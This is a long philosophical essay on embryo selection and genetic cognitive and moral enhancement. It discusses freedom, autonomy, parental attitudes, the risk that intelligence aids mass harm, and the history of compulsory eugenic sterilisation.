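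Harris answers that a person who stays in a room without knowing the door is locked is still not free to leave. In his more realistic examples, a government cancels your passport without telling you, or someone secretly swaps a dying patient's hoard of painkillers for sugar pills. You have lost something even if you never travel, and so has the patient who never takes the pills.

Harris is surely right about the loss, but his examples concern freedom, whereas his original claim was about virtue. If you stay at home to nurse your father, you deserve the same credit whether or not your passport would have let you go abroad. Cases like Frankfurt's remain controversial, as Harris points out, but they make it doubtful that virtue always requires the freedom to do wrong.

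A man whom the machine does stop deserves no credit for it. He could plan a murder every week, forget it each time, and be no better a person at the end of the year. Only his intended victims benefit. Savulescu and Persson think this benefit outweighs the lost freedom, and they cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. A torturer's freedom to torture seems to have little value, though Specker and colleagues quote Bronstein's doubt that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

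A greater worry is who would control the machine. Harris imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineering future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of banned acts, though the machine would stop its members from taking torture or the killing of innocent people off the list. Sparrow thinks the machine would make people unfree even if it never intervened. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy, like a slave whose master happens to be kind. Parents who select an embryo don't gain this kind of power, because they can't use the child's genes to change her mind once she is born.

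### Being the author of one's own life

The two even-tempered men are equally free to do wrong, but one owes his temper partly to somebody else's plan. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2001 that this difference matters for how people see themselves and each other. His argument doesn't assume that genes determine what people do.

Habermas thinks that to feel her life is her own, a person needs to see it as starting from something nobody else decided. Her parents will press their hopes on her as she grows up, but she can ask for their reasons, reject them, and eventually leave. If her parents also chose her genetic traits, she can't argue with that choice. Habermas also fears for equality, because adults can treat each other as equals when they could in principle change places, and a designed child could never change places with her designer. All children depend on their parents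 for being born, but Habermas regards that as different from depending on them for what they are like.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed. Most people would probably agree to seven more IQ points too, but Habermas is less sure, noting that even a good memory can be a curse for someone who wants to forget. He accepts that people can identify more easily with an ability than with a disposition. A daughter whose parents chose to make her intelligent can also use her intelligence to criticize their plans, including that choice.

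Presumed consent is less reliable for moral traits because some of them affect whether the child would approve of the choice. If parents selected a daughter for obedience, she would be likely to approve because she was obedient, so her approval would prove very little. This is much less of a problem with patience or honesty, since a patient woman can still decide that patience matters less than her parents thought. Habermas's argument therefore applies most strongly to selecting traits that would make a child agree with whoever chose them.

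How much Habermas's fear counts depends partly on psychology, and he admits that people might get used to the idea. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. In 2023 Susan Golombok and colleagues reported on 65 British families whose children were born with the help of egg donors, sperm donors or surrogates. At 20, these children were as well adjusted as others. However, nobody had selected them for their character, so the study doesn't test Habermas's fear directly.

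Embryo selection also fits Habermas's argument less well than editing does, because chance still produces the combinations that parents choose from. The genetic scores used to compare embryos are so imprecise that a daughter with an IQ of 120 could never know whether she was cleverer than her unborn siblings would have been. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, places Habermas in a line of critics that includes C. S. Lewis, and concludes that their objections resonate with many people but fail. That conclusion seems fair for selection as it now exists, but less clearly so for a future in which parents could specify a temperament in detail.

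### The right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*. Adults have rights that a baby can't use yet, such as the right to walk down the street, but cutting off the baby's legs would violate that right in advance. Parents must therefore hold such rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them.

Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three readings of that right. On the strong reading, parents must keep open every option they can. The moderate reading requires only a reasonable range of options, and the weak reading protects only the child's growing capacity to make choices. Feinberg sometimes favours the strong reading, as when he wants children to have "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible".

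Millum thinks this asks too much. In one of his examples, a church admits only people it baptised as infants, and a father declines its offer to baptise his daughter. In another, a mother takes a job in a new city, where her son's school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Each parent has closed off an option for good or made it much harder to take up, but neither seems to have wronged their child.

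Choosing intelligence is compatible with all three readings. If a safe edit could make a particular child more intelligent, the strong reading might even require it, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

Moral traits are harder to judge because they mainly affect what a person wants. Millum argues that the right to an open future should not cover this, since changing what adults want doesn't in itself violate their rights. A friend may put a man off whisky by explaining the evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer, whereas hypnotising him without his consent would be wrong because of the method. A gene, like hypnosis, can change what someone wants without any reasons being given, but an embryo has no judgement to bypass. The relevant test is therefore whether the child will be able to think for herself. Kindness and patience allow this, but extreme obedience, like brainwashing,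 prevents it and so is ruled out even on the weak reading.

In *No right to an open future*, Millum denies that children have any distinctive right to an open future, and bases whatever is sound in such claims on their interests and other rights. On this view, the verdict on obedience would stay the same, because children have a strong interest in being able to think for themselves.

### Accepting children as given

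Sandel thinks the child's autonomy is the wrong basis for objecting to genetic enhancement, since no child chooses their own genes, whether or not the parents do. He objects instead to the parents' attitude. He believes that parents should see children as gifts and be open to what the theologian William F. May called "the unbidden". In his view, good parents both accept their child and help the child improve, while parents who pick traits in advance care too much about improvement and too little about acceptance. He is just as critical of parents who push their children relentlessly at sport or school. He does not object to curing disease.

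This describes some buyers of intelligence scores very well, particularly those who hope for a place at a top school, but it fits others badly. A couple who need IVF anyway have to implant one of their embryos, and they may glance at the scores without wanting to control how the child turns out. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel that people who seek enhancement may simply want good things rather than mastery for its own sake.

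Parents who select for honesty seem less open to Sandel's objection. They probably aren't looking for something to boast about, and Sandel himself expects parents to shape their children's characters as they bring them up. But the child may suffer more if the choice fails. A boy who turns out selfish, and knows that his parents paid for a generous child, may feel that they regret having him, whereas doing badly at mathematics might only make him feel that he had disappointed them in one subject. Sandel's objection is therefore weaker against the motive for choosing moral traits but stronger about the possible consequences. It is mainly a reason for parents to examine their own attitude, because a clinic can't measure it.

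### A child who rejects her parents' values

One simple way to distinguish cognitive from moral enhancement is to say that intelligence widens a child's options while moral traits narrow them. In a hypothetical case, Ruth's parents belong to a strict religious farming community. At 19, she stops believing and wants to leave and become a nurse.

Intelligence would help Ruth catch up on years of schooling, and self-control would help her save money and study after a day's work. Kindness would make hurting her mother more painful, but it may also draw her to nursing. It would probably rule out a career in fraud, but her parents had no duty to preserve that option. Obedience is different because if Ruth were obedient enough, she might never seriously consider leaving.

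Parents who select for intelligence may also pressure the child to use it in ways they approve of. Suppose two professors choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and their son, Daniel, wants to be a gardener. His intelligence doesn't stop him, but his parents may tell him for years that he is wasting what they paid for. Changing their expectations would help him more than changing his genes.

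The common claim is therefore right about obedience but wrong about self-control, which many people count as a moral trait. Whether it is right about altruism depends on the amount. In 1982 the philosopher Susan Wolf pointed out that someone wholly devoted to doing good would have no time to play the oboe or read Victorian novels. A child 0.3 standard deviations more altruistic than average would easily have time for both. Parents who worry about their child's freedom should ask whether a trait would help her carry out her own plans, including plans they would hate. Intelligence and self-control would nearly always help her do that, but loyalty to the family's way of life would not.

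### Genes and upbringing

Parents shape their children's characters from birth, without the children's consent. Blackford defends Walker's comparison between genes and upbringing against the objection that genetic methods take away freedom or autonomy. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of Habermas, mentions parents who train a small child so intensively at tennis that the child will be fit for little else. Habermas accepts the comparison between such training and genetic modification, and condemns both.

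The tennis player Andre Agassi's father made him hit about 2,500 balls a day as a child, and Agassi left school at 14. He later wrote that he hated tennis but kept playing partly because he wasn't qualified to do anything else. No genetic score on sale today could restrict a child's life as much as this upbringing restricted his.

Critics of genetic enhancement often answer that people can undo their upbringing but not their genes. There is some evidence for this. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult American male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. The family environment explained 56% of the differences in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while the share explained by genes rose from 12% to 44%. As people get older, they seem to outgrow their parents' influence more easily than their own dispositions.

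A person who can't change their genes may still be able to change the trait. A 2017 meta-analysis of 207 studies by Brent Roberts and colleagues found that therapy and similar treatments changed people's personalities by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, typically within about six months. That is slightly more than parents could achieve by choosing among ten embryos. Most of the change was in emotional stability, and agreeableness changed much less. Some effects of upbringing, by contrast, are permanent. Few adults can lose the accent they grew up with, and some of the children who spent more than six months in Romania's orphanages under Ceaușescu still had serious difficulties as adults.

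Genes and upbringing therefore differ in reversibility only by degree, and for small genetic effects the difference isn't large. A more important difference is that parents can adjust an upbringing as they go. A father who sees his daughter crying on the tennis court can stop the lessons, and she can ask him to. Parents who choose an embryo decide before there is anyone to object, and they can't revise the choice when they find out what the child is like. This is a good reason to be more careful with genes than with lessons, especially if editing ever makes large changes possible. It is also a reason to avoid choosing narrow traits, which suit only the life the parents have in mind.

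Upbringing is worse than embryo selection in one respect, because it gives parents power over a child for eighteen years, while selection gives them none after the birth. Parents can also make their choice of embryo easier to contest by telling the child which scores they looked at and why, so the child can at least tell them they were wrong. In Golombok's study, families had fewer problems if the parents had told the child before the age of seven how he or she was conceived.

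## Whether intelligence is dangerous without better morals

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Savulescu worried that if people become cleverer without becoming morally better, the few who want to do enormous harm may find it easier to succeed. Seven more IQ points could help a scientist develop a vaccine, but they would help a terrorist just as much to develop a disease.

For nearly all of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think human morality evolved for that world and still suits it, while technology now lets people do harm across the globe and far into the future. They call the worst possible outcome *Ultimate Harm*, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They think a nuclear superpower could already cause it, and that millions of people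 may acquire the power to do so this century, for example through biological weapons.

Their argument consists of five claims, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups, and even single individuals, harm millions of people.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a population of billions is bound to include some of them, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
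4. Nobody can yet bring about so large a moral improvement, and nobody is likely to do so soon.
5. So scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still in that respect, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

This conclusion doesn't show that faster science is bad overall. Anaesthetics also do some harm, because some people become addicted to them, but almost nobody wants to go back to surgery without them. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu said that they had not tried to settle whether the bad effects of faster science outweigh the good ones.

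Persson and Savulescu want researchers to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, but many readers think they want cognitive enhancement stopped. Harris took them to be arguing that it should be "put on hold" until moral enhancement is perfect. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, found it hard not to infer that scientists should slow down. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would make no sense, since finding a means of moral enhancement will take a lot of science.

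The misreading is understandable, because the 2008 paper also called the growth of knowledge "bad for us", even without enhancement. Persson and Savulescu later went further and speculated that technological progress has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle its most dangerous products responsibly. But someone can believe this and still want more research to repair the damage, just as a patient who regrets a risky operation may need a second one.

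### Whether harm is easier than help

Persson and Savulescu supported their first claim with the case of Seung-Hui Cho, who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007. They said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a man tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board. A Dutch passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on him and probably saved them all, which was nine times as many people as Cho killed and took no longer.

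Persson and Savulescu answer that people rarely get the chance to save so many lives. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day, but Schuringa could save 290 people only because somebody else was trying to kill them. They accept that people in rich countries can save many lives by giving to charity, but point out that this depends on extreme inequality and on aid agencies that others have built. If there were equally efficient "harm agencies", a donor could presumably kill far more people than a driver can.

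Harris also cites vaccination, noting that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as Cho's shootings did. However, most of those children would have survived without the vaccine. About one polio infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, and 5% to 10% of the people it paralyses die. Even if every child would otherwise have caught the virus, saving 32 lives would take between 64,000 and 128,000 vaccinations.

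The eradication of smallpox is a better example for Harris. The disease killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since it was eradicated. Because eradication is permanent, the number of lives saved grows every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization's final campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while a group that released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Eradication therefore shows that people can do good on the same scale as the worst harm, but not that they can do it as easily.

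Persson and Savulescu add that blocking one weapon leaves others. Their example in 2011 was Ebola, for which the only vaccine they knew of worked in monkeys and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved a much better one in 2019, after a trial in Guinea. It protects against only one species of the virus, though that species has caused most of the deaths. The new vaccine weakens their example, but other research has strengthened their case. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

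They argue that harms are bigger than benefits, as well as easier to cause. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. A killer takes away the victim's whole future, they say, while a rescuer supplies just one of the countless things a person needs to have a future. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of benefiting people, which is making them better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a passenger on the Detroit flight would have died in the explosion if Schuringa had not intervened, but instead lived another forty years. By that definition, he gave her forty years of life, as much as a murderer would have taken by killing her the next day.

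Their argument about Ultimate Harm has the same problem. They argue that stopping a madman from setting off a doomsday machine does less good than setting it off would do harm, because another madman may succeed tomorrow. But if another madman is going to succeed tomorrow, the first would have deprived the world of only one day, so the good of stopping him still equals the harm he would have done.

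People who want to prevent Ultimate Harm have to succeed every time, while those who want to cause it need to succeed only once. The IRA made the same point after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, when it announced that it had to be lucky only once and she would have to be lucky always. The first claim is therefore right about what matters most for the argument, even though Harris is right that rescuers sometimes save far more people than killers kill.

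### Whether science is also the way out

Harris objects that slowing science would also harm people, because some die every day of diseases that cleverer researchers might have cured, and more will die the longer we wait for moral enhancement. He adds that people can be dangerous without malice. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned about the danger of foolish people in a connected world, and kindness won't stop a careless technician from making a mistake.

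In 1979 a Soviet factory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, reportedly because workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before the next shift. At least 66 people died. More careful workers might have prevented the accident, as Harris would expect. Better morals would also have prevented it, because the factory was making anthrax for weapons, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger of mass murder, but not that it would be enough to make the world safe.

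Harris's other examples, asteroids and new diseases, are threats that call for science and have little to do with anyone's character. How much they matter depends on whether the aim is to save lives or to prevent the end of humanity. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so faster vaccines could save many lives. But in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that natural disasters will destroy humanity's future in the next century at about one in 10,000, and the chance that engineered diseases will do so at about one in thirty. These are one person's judgements, but hardly anyone who studies the subject thinks nature is the greater threat. If the aim is only to prevent the end of humanity, Persson and Savulescu are right to focus on the dangers people create.

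Fenton's main objection is that Persson and Savulescu cannot get moral enhancement without the scientific progress they fear. Altering people's altruism through drugs or genes would take major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would speed up. Slowing science down would therefore leave humanity with its existing weapons and morals. Persson and Savulescu replied in *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), but according to *The current debate*, they left this point unanswered. In their reply to Harris the same year, they effectively concede it by saying that humanity's chances depend on "the continued advance of science".

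Fenton also thinks they underestimate what science has to offer. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They suggested that the gain is small because life is already good. Fenton replies that this is untrue of people who live with disease, disability or failed harvests. Fenton adds that staying out of the lottery is also risky, because climate change, for example, might become irreversible before people of ordinary ability find a solution.

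The reply about poverty is convincing, but climate change is a weaker example. Engineers have already made solar power cheap, and much of the remaining difficulty is deciding who will pay and getting voters to accept changes that mainly help people elsewhere or not yet born. That difficulty seems to reflect a lack of altruism at least as much as a lack of intelligence.

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence go further than Fenton and regard cleverer people as humanity's best hope. According to Mother Jones (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at a research institute working on how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that nobody alive is clever enough to solve the problem. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he accepts that it is easier to hurt than to help but draws the opposite conclusion from Persson and Savulescu. He argues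 that people need more intelligence because good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion reaches by chance. By comparison, choosing from ten embryos adds half a standard deviation. Such highly intelligent people might also make matters worse, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the possibility that many of them would choose to build AI. The most obvious objection is that they would grow up too late. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge estimates that they would need at least 40 to 50 years to make a difference, and adds that intelligence would not guarantee good values. Supporters concede in *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It) that the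 plan could work only if companies first stopped trying to build superhuman AI. They also expect modestly enhanced people to have much the same motives as everyone else, and those are the motives that worry Persson and Savulescu.

### Enhancing some people first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, try to escape the circle that Fenton describes. They propose a two-stage plan meant to take the danger of mass murder seriously without delaying either kind of enhancement more than necessary. First, only scientists working on moral enhancement would receive new forms of cognitive enhancement. Once those scientists had found a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement too, but nobody would have to take either.

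If moral enhancement were offered on its own, the people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it. Under Gordon and Ragonese's rule for the second stage, they could still refuse it, but they would have to do without the extra intelligence. The rule would also attract people who wanted a better memory but had no interest in becoming kinder.

One of the enhanced scientists might be a would-be mass murderer. Gordon and Ragonese think this is very unlikely in a small, carefully chosen group, and they would also require psychological screening. If one person in a million is that dangerous, the chance that a group of 1,000 scientists includes one is about one in a thousand. Screening would add less protection than it seems to, because a test that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about ten of the 1,000, and there would almost certainly be no dangerous person among them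 to find.

But the scientists may not be typical of the population, because people who want to misuse a technology have a reason to seek jobs that give them access to it. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion.

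Gordon and Ragonese also admit that the new enhancements could leak from the laboratory to the public. They consider this risk smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement. That is reasonable if the research is likely to succeed, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

The proposal suits drugs and brain implants much better than genes. Selecting an embryo can't ensure that the child will become a moral enhancement researcher, and the child would need about thirty years to become one. The second stage also relies on adults who volunteer and accept a condition, which an embryo can't do. A government could instead allow clinics to rank embryos for intelligence only if they also ranked them for moral traits, but no existing score for moral traits is good enough. American companies already sell the intelligence ranking without this condition, so the second stage has in effect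 begun without the first.

In 2015 Chris Gyngell and Simon Easteal argued that cognitive enhancement could reduce cognitive diversity, a worry that doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Anomaly and colleagues similarly fear that parents' separate choices could leave society with too few introverts. Kinder parents might be more willing to give up a small advantage for the sake of the group, but only if they knew which kinds of mind were becoming scarce, and even very altruistic parents can't know which kinds society will need decades later. This danger is less serious than Ultimate Harm because society would have time to notice the shortage and respond.

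### How much a small moral improvement would help

Persson and Savulescu's third claim is about a very rare kind of person, and a small change in the average of a trait can greatly change the number of people at its extremes. Suppose that malice follows a bell curve and that one person in a million, or 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion, is malicious enough to destroy humanity if they could. That threshold lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If everyone became less malicious by 0.1 standard deviations, a change too small to notice in any one person, the threshold would lie 4.85 above the new average. Only about 0.61 people in a million would then be beyond it, a 39% reduction.

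If only a tenth of people changed, and they were no more or less dangerous than others to begin with, the reduction would be a tenth as large, or about 4%. To see what this means for the risk, suppose also that each dangerous person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of succeeding:

| Who becomes less malicious | Dangerous people | Reduction | Chance of Ultimate Harm within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
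| Nobody | 8,200 | 0% | 56% |
| A tenth of people, by 0.1 standard deviations | 7,900 | 4% | 55% |
| Everyone, by 0.1 standard deviations | 5,000 | 39% | 39% |
| Everyone, by 0.3 standard deviations | 1,800 | 78% | 16% |

The one-in-a-million figures are invented, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. It shows that moral enhancement could greatly reduce the risk if everyone had it, but hardly at all if only a tenth did. The true effect of partial uptake would probably be even smaller, because malicious parents are unlikely to choose moral enhancement for their children. This is why Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that moral enhancement would have to be compulsory.

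Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, hopes that voluntary moral enhancement could be enough. Vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone, because a virus dies out when there are too few people left to infect. Bad behaviour also spreads from person to person, so each person who behaves better gives others less to imitate. There is some evidence of this for violence. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that each mass killing with guns in the United States prompts about 0.3 more, mostly within two weeks. If moral enhancement reduced both the original attacks and the tendency to copy them by 4%, the total would fall by about 5.5%, so the reduction in imitation adds a little to the benefit. But nobody would be left to imitate an attack that ended human life, so this added benefit can come only from reducing imitation of smaller, earlier attacks.

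The bell curve is the weakest assumption. Height follows one quite closely over most of its range, but some extremely short people have a rare mutation, and adding a millimetre to everyone's height would not make that mutation less common. Extreme malice may likewise come from brain injury, severe abuse or an unusual combination of causes. If so, a small change in the average would reduce the number of dangerous people by far less than 39%.

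Some people who attempt mass murder are not malicious in the ordinary sense. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had been taught that killing people could save the victims' souls, so more concern for others might not have stopped them. The existing genetic scores are particularly unsuitable here because they mostly capture impulsive rule-breaking, whereas building a biological weapon takes years of patience and self-control.

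Aum also shows why intelligence matters. The group had money and trained scientists, and before its nerve gas attack it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Nobody died, largely because it used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. A more capable group might have killed thousands.

Selecting embryos for intelligence could create more people who are both malicious and capable. Suppose that a biological weapon takes an IQ above 145, and that intelligence and malice are unrelated. About 11 people in the world would then be both clever enough and malicious enough. If everyone gained seven IQ points by selection, the number of people above 145 would roughly quadruple. Going by Herasight's figures, choosing for intelligence might also reduce antisocial behaviour by about 0.1 standard deviations. If malice fell by the same amount, there would be 39% fewer malicious people at any level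 of intelligence. The number who were both would therefore rise by a factor of about 4 × 0.61, or 2.4:

| | Without selection | If everyone gained seven IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| People with an IQ above 145 | 11 million | 44 million |
| Those who are also dangerously malicious | 11 | 27 |

Harris would point to the first row, and Persson and Savulescu to the second. Whether the world would be safer depends on whether 33 million more very clever people could stop 16 more very clever murderers. The defenders' chances look good if they have some warning and can develop vaccines quickly, but much worse if a single attack could succeed before anyone noticed. As science advances, attackers may also need less ability. If anyone could follow instructions for making a weapon, all 8,200 malicious people would be dangerous, and making people cleverer would hardly add to the threat.

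At the current scale, the danger is negligible. Only one American baby in forty is conceived by IVF, so even if all of them gained seven IQ points, the number of clever and malicious people born in the United States would rise by less than 4%. On these assumptions, fewer than one such person is born there per century.

People with power are a more immediate worry than lone attackers. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) observe that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes. A dictator doesn't need a high IQ, because he can employ intelligent people. Keeping people with these malevolent traits out of office would reduce this danger more than slightly changing everyone's character, and it requires no new science.

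Embryo selection would also be slow. Suppose that from 2027 every newborn were less malicious by 0.1 standard deviations. Adults would be no less malicious until the mid-2040s, and by 2067 these people would make up only about a third of all adults, so the number of dangerous adults would have fallen by about 13%. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding and applying a method of moral enhancement may take too long. Precautions that don't depend on anyone's character can work sooner. Only two laboratories in the world officially keep smallpox, and many of the companies that sell DNA by post already check whether an order matches a dangerous virus.

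## State power, eugenics and political opposition

Moral enhancement could greatly reduce the risk of mass murder only if nearly everyone had it, and probably only governments could arrange that. Governments have tried to improve people's minds and morals before. In the early twentieth century many scientists and politicians supported *eugenics*, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. About thirty American states passed laws that let officials sterilise people without their consent, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws.

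### Two sterilisation cases

Virginia's sterilisation law of 1924 applied to inmates of state institutions who had supposedly inherited insanity or low intelligence. Officials chose Carrie Buck, who was 18, as a test case, and eight of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) wrote in *Buck v. Bell* that a country that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination covered sterilisation too, and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

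The third generation was Buck's baby, Vivian. The main evidence against her was a social worker's remark that she looked "not quite normal", and she later made her school's honour roll. Buck had entered the institution after becoming pregnant while unmarried, so calling her "feeble minded" was partly a judgement on her morals. She said she had become pregnant when her foster parents' nephew raped her.

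Oklahoma's 1935 sterilisation law was openly about morals. It allowed the state to sterilise anyone with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had been convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. The jury had only to decide whether a vasectomy would damage his general health. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, Justice William O. Douglas (1942) struck the law down because it exempted embezzlement. A stranger who stole more than $20 from a shop's till three times could be sterilised, but a clerk who took the same money could not, however often he did it. Oklahoma had not tried to show that one kind of theft was heritable and the other wasn't. A genetic score trained on criminal convictions would have a similar fault, because it would also tend to miss respectable people who commit fraud.

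Chief Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result, but his main objection was that Skinner had had no chance to show that his own criminal tendencies weren't heritable. He still thought a state could sterilise people after a proper inquiry. The Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a law of 1933, most often for "feeble-mindedness". Examiners tested people's general knowledge, with questions such as what the capital of France is, and their moral understanding, with questions such as why nobody may burn down even their own house. Wrong answers to either kind of question could count against them.

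### Whether private choice is enough

In 2004 the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended what he called *liberal eugenics*. As Savulescu summarises it, Agar thinks enhancement should be permissible but not obligatory, and that it differs from Nazi eugenics partly because it isn't based on one idea of a desirable genome. Parents decide for the sake of their own child and may decline enhancement altogether. This is a real difference, because a couple can ignore a ranking of their embryos, while Carrie Buck could not refuse sterilisation.

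Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that two leading defenders of enhancement, Harris and Savulescu, can't rely on that difference. Both say that parents ought to enhance their children and that the state shouldn't make them. Sparrow thinks their premises lead elsewhere:

1. Parents ought to have the child with the best expected life.
2. In any given environment, one possible child nearly always has better prospects than the others.
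3. So parents in the same environment ought to aim for the same genes.
4. If good outcomes are what matter, anyone who can bring about better births has a reason to do so, including neighbours, charities and governments.
5. For the same reason, a right to reproductive freedom holds only while respecting it does more good than overriding it.
6. So coercion is justified whenever enough well-being is at stake.

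The third step has the strange consequence that a couple ought to implant a stranger's spare embryo if it has better prospects than any of their own. If one embryo had the best genes of all, everyone would have a reason to raise its identical twin. The fourth step would begin mildly, with disapproval of parents who don't select embryos, followed by a national "better babies" campaign and financial rewards. Sparrow points out that the old eugenics societies also tried to persuade people to have fitter families.

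Harris and Savulescu could respond with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. They could then use the non-identity problem to argue that parents who decide against selection harm no child, since selection would have produced a different child. Sparrow answers that governments jail polluters to protect future generations, even though environmental policy also changes who is born. He adds that a decision not to enhance can harm people who already exist. If a gene gave partial resistance to a dangerous infection, each family that went without it would make an epidemic more likely. In a welfare state, taxpayers would also support people whose parents could have given them better prospects.

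The tax argument applies to intelligence even at today's prices. Suppose the link between IQ and pay that Zagorsky found is causal, and that the government takes a quarter of any extra pay. Seven more IQ points would then raise tax revenue by roughly $400 to $1,100 a year. Over a forty-year career starting at age 20, and discounted by 3% a year, that revenue is worth about $5,000 to $14,000 at birth. Ranking the embryos costs $6,000. A finance minister could make a case for paying for the test, though some of the extra pay would otherwise have gone to other workers and been taxed anyway.

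The second step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest, because it may be impossible to rank a musician's life exactly against an engineer's. The fourth and fifth steps apply only to people who judge everything by its consequences. Savulescu and Kahane deny that procreative beneficence depends on judging everything that way. Sparrow finds this unconvincing, because other moral theories usually set minimum standards rather than tell people to produce the best result. But people commonly think that some acts, such as lying to a spouse, are wrong and that the police should not intervene in them.

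Sparrow is right that a strong moral reason to select would usually justify some official encouragement. Since 1998 American law has required millers to add folic acid to enriched flour to prevent brain and spine defects in babies, and hardly anyone calls this eugenics. Compelling parents to select embryos would be very different, because it would force women to undergo hormone injections and egg collection, and a gain of seven IQ points is far too small to justify that.

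Fowler (2014) defends state control of enhancement. Liberal democracies make children attend school, provide the schools and set the curriculum, and Fowler thinks the reasons for those policies support similar ones for enhancement. This is a good argument for public funding and quality rules, but a less convincing one for letting the state choose the enhancements, because a government can replace a bad syllabus within a few years but can't undo genetic changes in children who already have them. Sparrow also fears pressure from the market, which he considers a stronger social force today than the church. Even if no law requires enhancement, parents who refuse it may find that their children can't compete once most families use it.

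### Why moral enhancement invites compulsion

Parents have a selfish reason to want a clever child, so a government could encourage cognitive enhancement by lowering its price and letting them choose. Altruism mostly benefits strangers, so parents may prefer to leave it to other families. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why governments fund armies through taxes instead of donations. The people who most need moral enhancement are also unlikely to seek it.

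Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that if safe moral enhancements are ever developed, there are "strong reasons to believe ..." (quoted by Specker and colleagues). They compared such enhancements to education and to fluoride in the water. Gibson notes that they defended this view again in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

Comparisons with public health have been used to justify eugenics before. When Holmes upheld forced sterilisation, he cited a 1905 case in which a Massachusetts man was fined five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak. Someone vaccinated under protest can still campaign against vaccination, but someone who undergoes moral enhancement under protest may stop wanting to protest. Nobody could then tell whether the treatment had improved their judgement or only made them compliant.

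*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reviews techniques that change particular capacities, such as empathy, but don't improve moral decisions in general. More empathy might make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders. A government that imposed the same change on everyone could therefore make conflicts between groups worse.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić thinks moral enhancement should be voluntary, because compulsion would take away people's freedom to do right intentionally. He also distinguishes compulsory enhancement, which overrides a refusal, from involuntary enhancement of those who can neither agree nor refuse. All genetic enhancement of embryos is involuntary in this sense, so the political question is whether the parents may refuse. A law that made parents select for altruism would be compulsory for them and involuntary for the child.

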